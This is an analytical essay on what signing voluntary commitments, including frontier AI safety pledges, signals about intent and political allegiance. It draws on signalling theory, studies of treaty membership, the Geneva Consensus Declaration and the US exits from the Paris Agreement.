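# When signing a safety commitment becomes a signal of political allegiance

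## What does signing a voluntary commitment tell other people?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a party makes by choice and that no court or other authority can enforce. Governments have made such promises about greenhouse gas emissions, terrorist videos online and exports of sensitive technology. Since 2023, governments and companies have also made them about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A voluntary regime is a set of these commitments. Signature means any public act of joining, whether a minister signs a document, a company endorses a declaration or an organiser lists a name among the supporters.

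No court would punish a government for breaking a voluntary commitment, so a government that dislikes a text could sign it and then ignore it. Some governments do sign texts they have no plan to follow, but others refuse, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris AI summit of 2025. Both choices make more sense if governments care how others will interpret them.

Treaty law separates signing a treaty from being bound by it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, which follows United Nations definitions, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification shows that it is willing to continue the process and must in good faith refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the separate step that makes the treaty binding on that state. The time between signing and ratification lets a government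 win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, but a voluntary regime has no ratification step.

A text that binds nobody can still have legal consequences. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, has been working on a definition of these texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported its drafting committee's provisional wording: a written agreement among states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. (The committee left out private entities, so the definition doesn't cover a company's safety promise, although companies join voluntary regimes too.) The words "as such" allow for legal effects that arise in other ways. Some members pointed out that a non-binding agreement can still count as evidence of how states interpret a binding treaty, and the agreement may have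 binding effects under a participant's domestic law. Even an explicit statement that the text binds nobody is only "normally sufficient" to settle whether it is binding. A cautious legal adviser could therefore recommend refusing a harmless-looking declaration for legal reasons alone.

Voluntary commitments also differ in their technical content, meaning the parts that a party can carry out and an outsider can check, such as thresholds, tests, reporting duties, control lists and deadlines. A company's promise to develop AI responsibly has almost no technical content, but a promise to let an outside laboratory test each new model, and to publish the results within ninety days, has quite a lot. Anyone can check whether the company published on time. An allegiance signal is a signature or refusal that mainly shows which government, bloc or party the actor stands with, and even a commitment with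 no technical content can be used this way.

### Three messages and five audiences

A party that signs a voluntary commitment may be sending any of three messages. The first is "We will do this," which is about its own future conduct and so about the commitment's technical content. The second is "This issue matters," which a government can mean sincerely while doubting the proposed remedy. The third is "We stand with these people," meaning the other signatories and above all the sponsor, the government, company or body that launched the commitment and that the public identifies with it. A party can send all three with one signature, and it has little control over which of them an audience picks up on.

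The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how hard it is to separate the messages a signature sends. According to Elsig and Milewicz in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, a United Nations convention against the financing of terrorism, open for signature since December 1999, had 42 signatories before the attacks and 131 three months later. The text had not changed, so a new judgement of its wording cannot explain the rush. Governments were signalling that terrorism mattered, and very probably that they stood with the United States, but a count of signatures cannot distinguish the two. Elsig and Milewicz instead emphasise a consensus that formed among the diplomats in New York. A significant number of the signatory states were then slow to ratify.

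Rivals treat a voluntary commitment mainly as evidence of intent, and they are sceptical of it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, including by making a public promise. They expect an adversary to weigh the record of whoever makes the promise, and to wonder whether the same officials will still be in charge, and still hold the same views, once the United States has the power it promised not to abuse.

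To allies and partners, signing more often signals shared values. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked at American statements on "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy. CSET judges that these statements send a powerful message about what the United States stands for, but that they risk a rift with partners who do not share the principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. A diplomat who drafts such a text with only friendly governments in mind may still offend a government whose cooperation the safety regime needs.

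Voters are also an audience, and sometimes the main one. Elsig and Milewicz cite the Clinton administration, which signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, partly to show important constituencies that it represented their interests. The United States never ratified it. The same administration signed the founding statute of the International Criminal Court to have a say in how the court developed. Wanting influence is an ordinary reason to sign a text one has doubts about, but outsiders can mistake it for enthusiasm or loyalty.

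*The Company States Keep* (2013), a book on international economic organisations, argues that investors demand less interest on an emerging market's debt when it joins organisations with responsible members, because it looks safer, and more when it joins ill-behaved ones, because it looks riskier. Economic organisations require much more of their members than a summit declaration does, so signing a declaration presumably has a smaller effect. But the investors are judging a newcomer by the other members, which is the same inference that can make a signature a signal of allegiance.

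The last audience for a signature is the government's own officials, whom it tells that they did their job well. Diplomats who spend months on a text acquire a stake in it, which Elsig and Milewicz call a "ties-that-bind" effect. They become attached to the wording. A deputy head of the Brazilian delegation to the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, was happy to find an article that reproduced the delegation's instructions almost word for word. They also form ties to the other negotiators, who have traded concessions and expect each other to honour the bargain. Elsig and Milewicz tested the idea on 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, and found that taking part in the negotiations made signature more likely but did not lead to prompt ratification. A signature that looks like a sign of political loyalty may therefore reflect the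 fact that the signatory's own diplomats helped to write the text.

### Why a cheap signature proves little about intent

Whether a rival or a voter should believe a promise depends on how much someone insincere would lose by making it. Suppose two governments, one sincere and one not, are deciding whether to sign a declaration on testing AI models. Onlookers think each is equally likely to be the sincere one. A government's reputation is worth 10 points to it if onlookers become certain it is sincere, 5 if they remain at fifty-fifty, and nothing if they believe it is insincere. A government loses 1 point by attending the signing ceremony.

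| What signatories accept | Sincere government | Insincere government |
|---|---|---|
| A promise only | 5 − 1 = 4, so it signs | 5 − 1 = 4, so it signs |
| A promise, with a loss of 3 points for breaking it | 5 − 1 = 4, so it signs | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, so it signs |
| Outside inspectors from the first day | 10 − 1 − 4 = 5, so it signs | 10 − 1 − 15 = −6, so it refuses |

If the commitment is a bare promise, both governments sign, because refusing would make them look bad and the ceremony is the same burden for each. Economists call this pooling, which means that sincere and insincere parties act alike. Onlookers who thought a government was as likely to be sincere as not will still think so after it signs. The promise was cheap talk, a statement that is no harder to make insincerely than sincerely. Adding inspectors changes the result because the two governments would lose different amounts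 by signing. The sincere one already runs the tests and loses 4 points from the disruption, while the insincere one would have to give up work it wants to keep and would lose 15. Only the sincere government now signs, so signing is a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would lose too much by copying. Onlookers would learn nothing from a ceremony that took 4 points from both governments, because the signal depends on the two losing different amounts.

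The middle row matters most for voluntary regimes, because public promises usually rely on the embarrassment of breaking them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by committing resources immediately, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by creating audiences that will punish them if they do not follow through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to institutions, which might influence states either as commitments or as costly signals. A voluntary signature works mostly by tying hands, and the punishment is often weak. In the example, a loss of 3 points does not deter the insincere government. The loss would have to exceed 9 points to ensure that it did not sign, because a signature that only sincere governments gave would be worth the full 10.

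Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about a case where the potential gains are much larger. An aggressive state that expects enormous gains from breaking its word can feign restraint and renege later, unless the punishment outweighs those gains. They doubt that it would, because it is unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit.

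CSET adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's pair and gives AI examples of all four. Public commitments to test models tie the sender's hands. Licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Sustained verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres, creates instalment costs, which the sender keeps paying. Investment in interpretable AI models is a reducible cost, paid up front and perhaps recovered later. Apart from the bare public commitment, nearly all of these examples are technical content, so a regime without it loses most of its ability to show who is sincere.

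### Why it still works as a badge

A signature can carry information even when signing is easy. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when talk that costs the speaker nothing is believable. In one example, a firm must give an applicant called Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and does not know her ability. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and be miserable in it if she were not, she can tell the firm the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, the firm can't rely on her word, because she would claim high ability either way. Farrell and Rabin call a claim "self-signaling" when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

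Nearly every government and company would like a reputation for sincerity about safety, but often only some want to be known for a particular allegiance. A government close to Washington wants others to know it, while a government close to Beijing generally does not want to be thought close to Washington, because its own friends would object. So a signature that proves next to nothing about future testing can still be good evidence of geopolitical alignment, meaning how close a state stands to another in alliances and foreign policy. A company's signature can likewise be good evidence of its political allegiance when signing pleases one party and risks annoying the other.

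A signature shows allegiance only under certain conditions. Some states want good relations with both camps and will sign whatever is offered, so their signatures reveal no more about allegiance than about intent. People also have to associate the commitment with a camp, usually through its sponsor. If the sponsor's friends and opponents have all signed, another signature doesn't show loyalty to either side. Farrell and Rabin point out that it can always be rational for listeners to treat cheap talk as noise, so its meaning depends on shared usage. That usage can change, and when a sponsor loses an election or falls out with its neighbours, signing the same text may come to mean something quite different.

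### How signatures can persuade people at home

Signalling can also help a regime. The best evidence for this comes from environmental treaties, where signing can convey that an issue matters. *Signaling by Signature* (Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward, 2016) tries to explain why signing affects ratification, when scholars had usually considered it insignificant. It focuses on domestic veto players, the people or bodies, such as a legislature, whose consent a government needs before it can ratify. The paper models a signalling game on two levels. Internationally, governments sign in public, and some of them are well informed about the problem. At home, veto players see who has signed and decide whether to let ratification go ahead. If several well-informed governments have signed, the veto players can infer that the issue is important and may drop their opposition.

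Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 30% chance that a pollutant is a serious danger, and that a well-informed government would sign a treaty on it 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 40% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, one such signature raises the legislature's estimate to about 46%, and three signatures, each decided independently, raise it to about 77%. A signature from a government that knew nothing about the danger, and was equally likely to sign in either case, would not change the estimate.

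Hugh-Jones and colleagues tested the argument on 126 international environmental agreements. Treaties were more likely to be ratified when their signatories included countries with high levels of general knowledge or of knowledge specific to the issue. This is consistent with a signature persuading others because of what the signatory knows. It is also consistent with knowledgeable governments preferring better-drafted treaties, which legislatures would have approved anyway. A later paper, *Signing as Signalling in International Environmental Agreements* (Nazarova, Di Maria and Lazarova, 2024), supports the broader claim that signing affects ratification. It examined 52 agreements and 203 countries from 1975 to 2017 and found that signing significantly increased the probability of ratification.

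A voluntary regime doesn't need ratification, so the result applies only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. A parliament has to vote money for a testing institute, and a company's board has to accept a delayed product, and either might take the view of well-informed outsiders seriously. But they can learn from those outsiders only if each one made up its own mind. If the three governments in the example signed as a bloc, with two following the first, their signatures together provide only as much evidence as one, and the legislature should raise its estimate only to 46%. If the first government signed out of loyalty to the sponsor and would have done so whatever the science showed, the estimate should stay at 30%.

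Signing to show allegiance can thus remove the information that makes signatures useful. It may do further harm if parties who care mainly about who signed lose interest in the text. Does this signalling damage a regime's technical content, through softer wording or laxer practice, and if so, can the regime's designers prevent it?

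## How can one tell allegiance from a judgement of the text?

A government that signs a declaration to please an ally will usually explain its decision by talking about the problem and the text, and its ministers may half believe what they say, so asking them is not much use. Political scientists have instead looked at a very large number of decisions about joining something and tested whether friendship between governments predicts them, after allowing for the practical benefits.

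### Allies and trading partners

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, did this for 231 international organisations whose work includes economic cooperation, from 1949 to 2014. A state deciding whether to join one of these organisations faces a choice similar to joining a voluntary regime, since it may want what the organisation does or may want to be seen with its members. The organisations differ from voluntary regimes in that they have charters and some make binding rules. Davis and Pratt left out organisations that take any state that applies, such as the Universal Postal Union, and pairings that geography rules out, such as Sweden and the African Union. This left 570,695 observations, each covering one state, one organisation and one year. The state was a member in 36.9% of them.

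Davis and Pratt measured geopolitical alignment mainly by the share of an organisation's members with which the state had a formal alliance. They also noted whether the state was allied with the member that had the largest economy. As a check, they used the similarity of states' voting records in the United Nations General Assembly. They used trade with the members to represent the rival explanation, that states join organisations whose members they do business with.

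Alliances and trade both predicted membership. With trade and other factors held constant, a state whose share of allies among the members was one standard deviation higher was about six percentage points more likely to be a member (41% against 35%). An alliance with the largest economy added twelve points, as much as alliances with more than half of the other members. Alliances predicted membership most strongly when an organisation was being founded.

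Perhaps the best evidence comes from 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. In the five years after such a change, states were more likely to enter organisations containing their new allies and less likely to enter those containing their old ones. Trade and geography seldom change that fast, so they probably do not explain the shift. Alliances did not predict which states would leave an organisation, but states left in only 0.12% of observations, so the study is little help in understanding governments that leave a regime and later rejoin it.

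These results give the average effect of an alliance. To find out how much each motive counted overall, Davis and Pratt used a finite mixture model, a statistical method that assumes two different processes produced the data. One equation predicts membership from alliances and ignores trade, and the other predicts it from trade and ignores alliances. The model then combines them:

chance of membership = w × (alliance equation) + (1 − w) × (trade equation)

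The weight w on the alliance equation lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from one observation to the next. It rises when the alliance equation predicts what the state did better than the trade equation does. Suppose the two equations start with equal weight, and for a particular state the alliance equation gives an 80% chance of membership and the trade equation 20%. If the state is a member, w rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the state is both an ally and a big trading partner, both equations might give 80%, in which case its membership doesn't help distinguish the two motives and w stays at 50%.

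Over the whole sample, the weight was 44.1% on geopolitical alignment and 55.9% on trade. When Davis and Pratt counted only ties with the largest economy, the weight on geopolitical alignment rose to 56.0%. The model assigned very few observations entirely to one motive, so the typical decision involved both, and the 44% is not the share of governments that joined for political reasons. The weight on geopolitical alignment was about 30% for democracies and 51% for non-democracies.

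How far this applies to a safety declaration depends partly on what sort of problem governments think they are dealing with. When Davis and Pratt looked beyond economic organisations, they found that alliances predicted membership most strongly in security organisations and least in environmental ones. They attributed this to environmental bodies having fewer favours to give allies. An AI declaration might resemble either a security agreement or an environmental one.

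### What the reviewers of *Discriminatory Clubs* objected to

Davis developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Discriminatory Clubs*, which treats international organisations as clubs whose members pick their friends. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025) explains that founders keep the entry rules vague so that they can use their discretion, and that allies then get in faster and on easier terms than rivals. *Discriminatory Clubs* also has cases in which neither friendship nor the organisation's work was the main attraction. Japan, for example, joined the Universal Postal Union in 1877 as part of a campaign to be treated as a fully sovereign country and escape unequal trade treaties. Status is thus a third motive, and an outsider could easily mistake it for either of the others.

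Stone (2023), in a review of Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*, points out that alliances and United Nations votes both predict membership but may be proxies for something else, such as a shared culture, ideology or set of humanitarian values. If so, some states join together because they agree with each other, and what looks like allegiance is a judgement of the text. Davis accepts that states choose their allies too, which makes it hard to say what causes what.

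Stone also pointed out that the same pattern could arise because states apply to clubs of like-minded states or because clubs turn away states they don't like. For most organisations, the records include only when a state joined, not whether others applied. The World Trade Organization is an exception, and its records show that alliances predicted both who applied and who got in. Even so, a state that expected a rejection might not have applied. Anyone may sign an open declaration, so only the first explanation can apply, which is a good reason not to treat 44% as an estimate for declarations.

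Gutner (2024), in another review of *Discriminatory Clubs*, offers a counterexample. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched, had 57 founding members, including Britain, France, Germany and India, none of which shares China's security interests. Gutner allows that geopolitical alignment may help to explain why the United States and Japan stayed out. The example shows that an observer who inferred a government's motive from its bloc would often be wrong, though one bank does not refute a statistical claim, particularly one that gives trade more than half of the weight.

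### Do governments get anything for signing?

If countries signed mostly as favours to powerful friends, the friends would presumably return some of those favours. Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons looked for such rewards for signing human rights treaties, in research that MIT News described in *Why sign rights treaties?* They took the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention Against Torture and an optional complaints procedure attached to each, and checked whether 120 developing countries received more foreign aid, trade agreements or investment agreements after committing themselves between 1986 and 2010. They found no sign of this. Press releases from the US State Department over fifteen years, and from the European Union since 1987, also very rarely praised an autocratic leader for joining.

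Nielsen thinks domestic politics is a more likely explanation. A semi-autocratic leader may find it easier to accept a treaty than to let the opposition into parliament. The leaders of a new democracy may want to make it harder for a successor to bring back the old system.

This counts against the idea that Western governments buy these commitments. It is weaker evidence about allegiance signals in general, because the research concerned ratification, which is a bigger step than signature, and because a United Nations covenant has no single sponsor to please. A sponsor can also reward a friend quietly, or simply not punish it. Still, anyone who explains a signature as a favour should be able to name what the signatory got or hoped to get.

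### Five tests for a single case

Large samples can suggest how suspicious to be at first, but they can't show why a particular government signed a particular text. Five questions help with that.

One test is whether a country's position changes with its government while the text stays the same. Hungary gave notice in 2025 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. Insight Hungary's *Hungary's new government reverses ICC withdrawal plan* (2026) reports that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced the reversal in May 2026, and the United Nations' notice *Hungary* (2026) dates the cancellation to 29 May. The court's statute had not changed, so the reason for the reversal must have been domestic. The United States has likewise left and rejoined the Paris Agreement on climate change as presidents changed. Technical advice is unlikely to have driven such a reversal, because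 civil servants' advice on the same clauses doesn't normally reverse in a week. The test doesn't show whether the new ministers have different allies or different beliefs.

The most direct of the five questions is whether the actor accepted the same content from another sponsor, since this keeps the content fixed and changes the sponsor. The United States, for instance, accepted commitments on terrorist material online in 2017 that were similar to those it refused in 2019. But the content is almost never exactly the same. The later text may add a clause, a secretariat or a financial cost, and a government may also decline to repeat a promise because it sees no point in doing so.

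Does bloc predict signing better than exposure or capacity? Exposure is how much a party stands to lose from the problem, and capacity is whether it can do what the text asks. Davis and Pratt's study is a version of this question on a grand scale, with trade in place of exposure. A declaration with thirty signatories won't support a regression worth having, but one can look for telling pairs. If a landlocked state signs a declaration on oil tankers alongside its allies, and a state with a long coast and a different set of allies refuses, bloc looks more important than exposure. (The coastal state may of course have stricter rules already.)

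One test is whether a government's conduct matches its signature. A government that signs and then does nothing may have cared only about being on the list. A more informative case is a government that does everything the text requires after refusing to sign, because it can hardly have objected to the content. But conduct takes years to appear and depends on money and staff, so a poor state can sign sincerely and then fail to hire a single inspector.

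One test is whether a government's stated reasons fit the clauses. If it objects to paragraph 4, proposes new wording and signs when it gets that wording, it was judging the text. If it complains about something the text doesn't contain, it probably wasn't. A good fit deserves less weight than a bad one, because a government can easily give reasons it doesn't hold, and a competent legal adviser can find an objectionable clause in almost anything. Some bad fits are innocent, as when diplomats give a vague reason because the real one would offend somebody.

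### How far one observation should move an onlooker

Each test provides evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, but none is conclusive. Bayes' rule turns that evidence into a probability. As an illustration, suppose an onlooker thinks allegiance and a judgement of the text are equally likely explanations for a refusal, then learns that the same government accepted nearly identical content from a friendlier sponsor. Suppose this would happen 60% of the time if allegiance were the explanation and 10% of the time if the government was judging the text. The observation is six times as likely under allegiance, so the odds of allegiance rise from 1:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%.

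The answer depends heavily on how likely the onlooker thought allegiance was beforehand. An onlooker who gave it only a 10% chance would start with odds of 1 to 9. The same observation would still multiply the odds by six, making them 6 to 9, or a 40% chance, so this onlooker should still think a judgement of the text more likely.

Observations with a common cause count as only one piece of evidence, as do signatures given as a bloc. A new government often changes its signature, its stated reasons and its conduct in the same month. Someone who scored those as three separate results would become nearly certain of their conclusion because of a single election.

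The 86% also differs from Davis and Pratt's 44% because it is the onlooker's confidence that one explanation is right, while the 44% is closer to the share of influence that one motive had across many decisions. A government could be 86% likely to have signed mainly out of allegiance and still have had good reasons to like the text.

### A hard case: the Geneva Consensus Declaration

The change-of-government test looks most decisive for the Geneva Consensus Declaration on women's health and the family, on which the United States has reversed itself twice. The first Trump administration launched it in October 2020 with Brazil, Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia and Uganda. Kelly Craft, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, sent the text to the Secretary-General with a list of 34 signatories; it is annexed to Craft (2020), *Letter dated 2 December 2020 from the Permanent Representative*.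 The signatories reaffirm that there is no international right to abortion and that states have no international obligation to finance or facilitate it. They also commit to supporting the family as foundational to society. The Declaration has almost no technical content, since the signatories accept no thresholds, deadlines or reporting duties.

President Biden ordered the United States to withdraw its signature on 28 January 2021, eight days after taking office. On 24 January 2025, four days into the second Trump presidency, the United States told the other signatories that it would rejoin. The wording had not changed, and the US health department was still publishing the same clauses in May 2026.

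Anyone who applied the 86% calculation to these flips would conclude that the American signature was a badge of allegiance. The calculation would be sound and the conclusion wrong, because "a judgement of the text" covers two different things. Officials can assess whether the commitments are workable, or ministers can decide whether they believe in them. Elections rarely affect the first kind of judgement, but they affect the second all the time. Separating the two changes the result, again with illustrative numbers:

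| Explanation | Probability before the flip | Chance of a flip if it is true | Probability after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to a party or camp | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Conviction about the values in the text | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Assessment of whether the commitments are workable | 33% | 10% | 8% |

The flip nearly rules out the technical explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish allegiance from conviction.

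Both administrations changed funding rules as well as the signature, which is good evidence of conviction. An administration that only wanted to advertise its loyalties could have changed the signature and left the grants alone. Biden ordered the withdrawal from the Declaration in one clause of his *Memorandum on Protecting Women's Health at Home and Abroad* (2021), which also restored money to the United Nations Population Fund and revoked the Mexico City Policy. That policy denies American aid to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion, even if they use other funds to do so. Ronald Reagan announced it in 1984. Clinton rescinded it, George W. Bush reinstated it, Obama rescinded it again and Trump expanded it, all before the Declaration existed. Trump reinstated it again in *The Mexico City Policy* (2025), on the same day that the United States moved to rejoin the Declaration.

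The aid rule may itself be partly a party badge, since its reversal at six successive changes of party looks like ritual. But the reversals have real effects on clinics, and many people choose a party because of what they believe about abortion. Conviction and party allegiance may therefore not be distinct in the minds of the people deciding.

The other tests help more. One is whether the actor accepted the same content elsewhere, and at first it points to allegiance. The Declaration borrows some of its wording from the programme that governments, including the Clinton administration, adopted at a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994. That wording includes the clause that abortion should never be promoted as a method of family planning, and a later Democratic administration refused a text containing it. But the Declaration also adds new material, such as a commitment to reproductive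 health "without including abortion", which a supporter of the Cairo programme could sincerely reject.

The stated reasons for leaving the Declaration fit its clauses fairly well. C-Fam, a campaign group that supports the Declaration, reports in *Letter Revealed Announcing U.S. Withdrawal from Pro-Life Declaration* that American diplomats told the other signatories that parts of it clashed with the administration's policies on women's health, gender equality and LGBTQI equality. The Declaration never mentions LGBTQI people, so that objection must be to its language about the family. Brazil, which had helped to launch the Declaration under Jair Bolsonaro, left in January 2023 under Lula. Agência Brasil (2023) reported the new government's explanation that the text took too narrow a view of reproductive rights and of the family, which also matches the wording.

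The reasons given for joining have been less steady, though the Declaration's text has not changed. Craft's letter listed four aims, including every nation's sovereign right to make its own laws protecting life. The official statement on rejoining, which Right Now Oregon reprinted as *United States Renewed Membership in the Geneva Consensus Declaration* (2025), also listed four aims, but replaced sovereignty with working together across the United Nations system. Nine months later, the deputy secretary of state again cited sovereignty at an event marking the Declaration's fifth anniversary, which the Center for Reproductive Rights, an opponent of the Declaration, described in *The Trump administration celebrates*.

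The years when the United States was outside the Declaration are the most informative, because they show which governments wanted it without its sponsor. No other signatory had left by the end of April 2021. C-Fam's *Colombia Joins Pro-Life Geneva Consensus Declaration* reports that Guatemala, Russia and Colombia all joined within a few months, the last in May 2022. None of them can have been trying to please the Biden administration, and Russia was not an American ally. Colombia then left within months under a new president, Gustavo Petro, according to The Brazilian Report. These governments had their politics at home in common. Some may have hoped the Republicans would remember them kindly on returning to power, but a government wanting American favour in 2022 had much better ways of getting it.

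Allegiance has become a more plausible motive for new members since 2025. The United States took back leadership of the Declaration from Hungary in June 2026 and began recruiting. Lucas (2026), in *Trump amplia aliança internacional contra o aborto que já reúne 46 países*, reported that Honduras, Algeria and Trinidad and Tobago joined on 23 September, on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly, bringing the total to 46. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, a critic of the Declaration, notes in *Geneva Consensus Declaration* that Valerie Huber, who designed it as an American official, has called it one of the country's "most underused diplomatic assets". However, Bolivia declined an invitation, according to documents the group obtained and reported on in *U.S. Pushes Expansion of the Anti-Abortion and Anti-LGBTQ+ Geneva Consensus Declaration* (2026).

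Argentina, which signed in August 2026, shows that a government can sign both out of allegiance and because it agrees with the text. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Bethany Kozma, the American official at the ceremony, thanking Argentina for its friendship and, in an interview, talking about stronger families and falling birth rates. Cullinan (2026), in *US Assumes Control Over Global Anti-Abortion Geneva Consensus Declaration*, calls President Javier Milei a key Trump ally and finds it ironic that Argentina signed when abortion there is legal on request up to 14 weeks. That law doesn't breach the Declaration, which leaves abortion law to each country, so under the conduct test it is weak evidence that the signature was an empty gesture. Milei's party also tried to repeal the law in 2024, giving up only after a public outcry, and Cullinan reports that his government has since failed to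 pay for the drugs and equipment abortions require. Milei very likely believes in the Declaration and also likes being seen with Trump.

So the American reversals look mostly like conviction, as does the Declaration's survival from 2021 to 2025. The recent recruiting looks more like a mixture of conviction and allegiance, and an outsider can't tell the proportions from the public record.

### Mixed motives and shared interests

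Part of the difficulty is that officials in the same government may have different motives. A health minister may want the text, a foreign minister may want to be seen with the sponsor, and the head of government may agree to sign because both are asking. In that case, there is no single motive for the tests to find. A finding of allegiance also does not mean that the government will ignore its commitments, because a state that signs to please a powerful friend may carry out every clause for the same reason.

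The harder problem is that allies often have the same interests, since they tend to trade with each other, fear the same neighbours and share intelligence about the same threats. Two allies that both border a hostile state have good reason to want the same controls on missile parts, even without an alliance. If they join an export-control regime together, both bloc and exposure would have predicted it, so their joining doesn't show which one explains it, however large the signing ceremony. This is the case in the mixture model where both equations give 80%.

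The useful cases are those in which a state's friendships and its interests favour different choices. Britain, France and Germany joined a Chinese bank that their most important ally had refused to join, which suggests that they judged the bank on its merits. Russia signed a declaration that one American administration had written and its successor had disowned, which suggests that it liked the text, or at least wanted to embarrass Washington. Such cases are uncommon, and where a regime hasn't produced any, an observer usually can't do much better than their initial guess.

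## What do the climate pledges show?

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change twice and left it twice, though the text did not change. Its goal, set in 2015, is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and if possible to 1.5°C. The agreement requires so little of reluctant parties that avoiding costs is a weak explanation for leaving.

### Targets that each state writes for itself

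Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* explains that each party to the Paris Agreement designs its own plan for cutting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, and should make it more ambitious every five years. All parties must report their emissions and progress under common, binding rules. The agreement is a treaty, so a state joins by ratification or an equivalent legal step, but no court or committee can punish it for missing its target. The targets therefore work like voluntary commitments with binding reporting duties attached.

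American governments did much to produce this design. The United States insisted that the emissions aim for rich countries in the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, not be legally binding. It never sought to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, partly because the protocol contained no commitments for developing countries whose emissions were growing. Under the Paris Agreement, both rich and poor countries write their own targets. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, explained in Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026) that Barack Obama joined without asking the Senate, on the ground that the agreement put no binding legal obligations on the United States.

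A new government that thinks its predecessor's target would cost too much can ignore the target and stay in the agreement, submit a weaker one, or leave. Submitting a weaker target would bring complaints, since updates are supposed to become more ambitious, and leaving also frees the government from the reporting duty. All three choices have nearly the same effect on its power stations and cars, but leaving is by far the best way to tell everyone what it thinks.

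### The exits and the return

| President | Step | Signed or notified | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Signed and then joined the Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 (signature) | 4 November 2016 |
| Donald Trump | Left the Paris Agreement | November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Joe Biden | Rejoined the Paris Agreement | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Donald Trump | Left the Paris Agreement again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
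| Donald Trump | Gave notice of leaving the framework convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

A party to the Paris Agreement can't give notice of withdrawal until the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and must then wait another year to leave, according to the United Nations (2025) notice of the second American exit. Trump announced the first exit in 2017, but the waiting periods delayed it until the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Based on the dates in 21st Century Chronicle, the United States was then outside the agreement for only 107 days.

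On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. These included the framework convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (which assesses climate science for governments) and 16 other organisations concerned with climate, biodiversity or clean energy. No state had ever announced that it would leave the convention, and in Trump's first term American officials had participated constructively in its meetings. The United Nations (2026) received formal notice on 27 February, so the United States will remain a party until 27 February 2027.

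The order made little immediate difference to the convention because the United States had already stopped sending delegations and paying its budget contributions during 2025. It had also failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions that year. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the exit was symbolically huge but changed little in practice.

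Leaving the convention may still be hard to undo. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. Sue Biniaz, a lawyer who helped to design the Paris Agreement, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argue that the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid, so a president could rejoin the convention in 90 days and the agreement 30 days later. Depledge thinks the Senate would have to approve the convention again, and sees no way for the country to return. No court has settled the question. If Depledge is right, Trump has prevented his successors from reversing his decision, which would make leaving the convention a much costlier signal than leaving the Paris Agreement.

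### Cost, fairness and sovereignty

The administration has given its own reasons. In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House complained that many of the 66 bodies promote "radical climate policies" and global governance that conflicts with American sovereignty, and that taxpayers had spent billions on them with little return. The complaint that climate agreements are unfair to the United States goes back to Kyoto. Four cabinet secretaries repeated it in August 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, which ruled out any environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly burdens the United States".

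Countries set their own targets, which weakens the cost and fairness arguments for leaving. One American government chose the country's target, and the next could have replaced it. A president who thought China was promising too little could also have promised less in return. Payments to other countries are a better objection, but the government could stop those without leaving. Before the order of January 2026, Trump's administration had already cancelled $4 billion pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries.

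The argument from sovereignty holds up better. Someone who objects in principle to reporting to a United Nations body has a reason to leave however light the duties are, and a cautious lawyer might worry that American judges would use the pledge to interpret domestic law. The exit may also reflect sincere belief. Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", and the administration has encouraged fossil fuels and cut climate research, much as the two sides in the dispute over the Geneva Consensus Declaration changed funding rules along with their signatures. But none of those policies required an exit, so leaving mostly added a public announcement.

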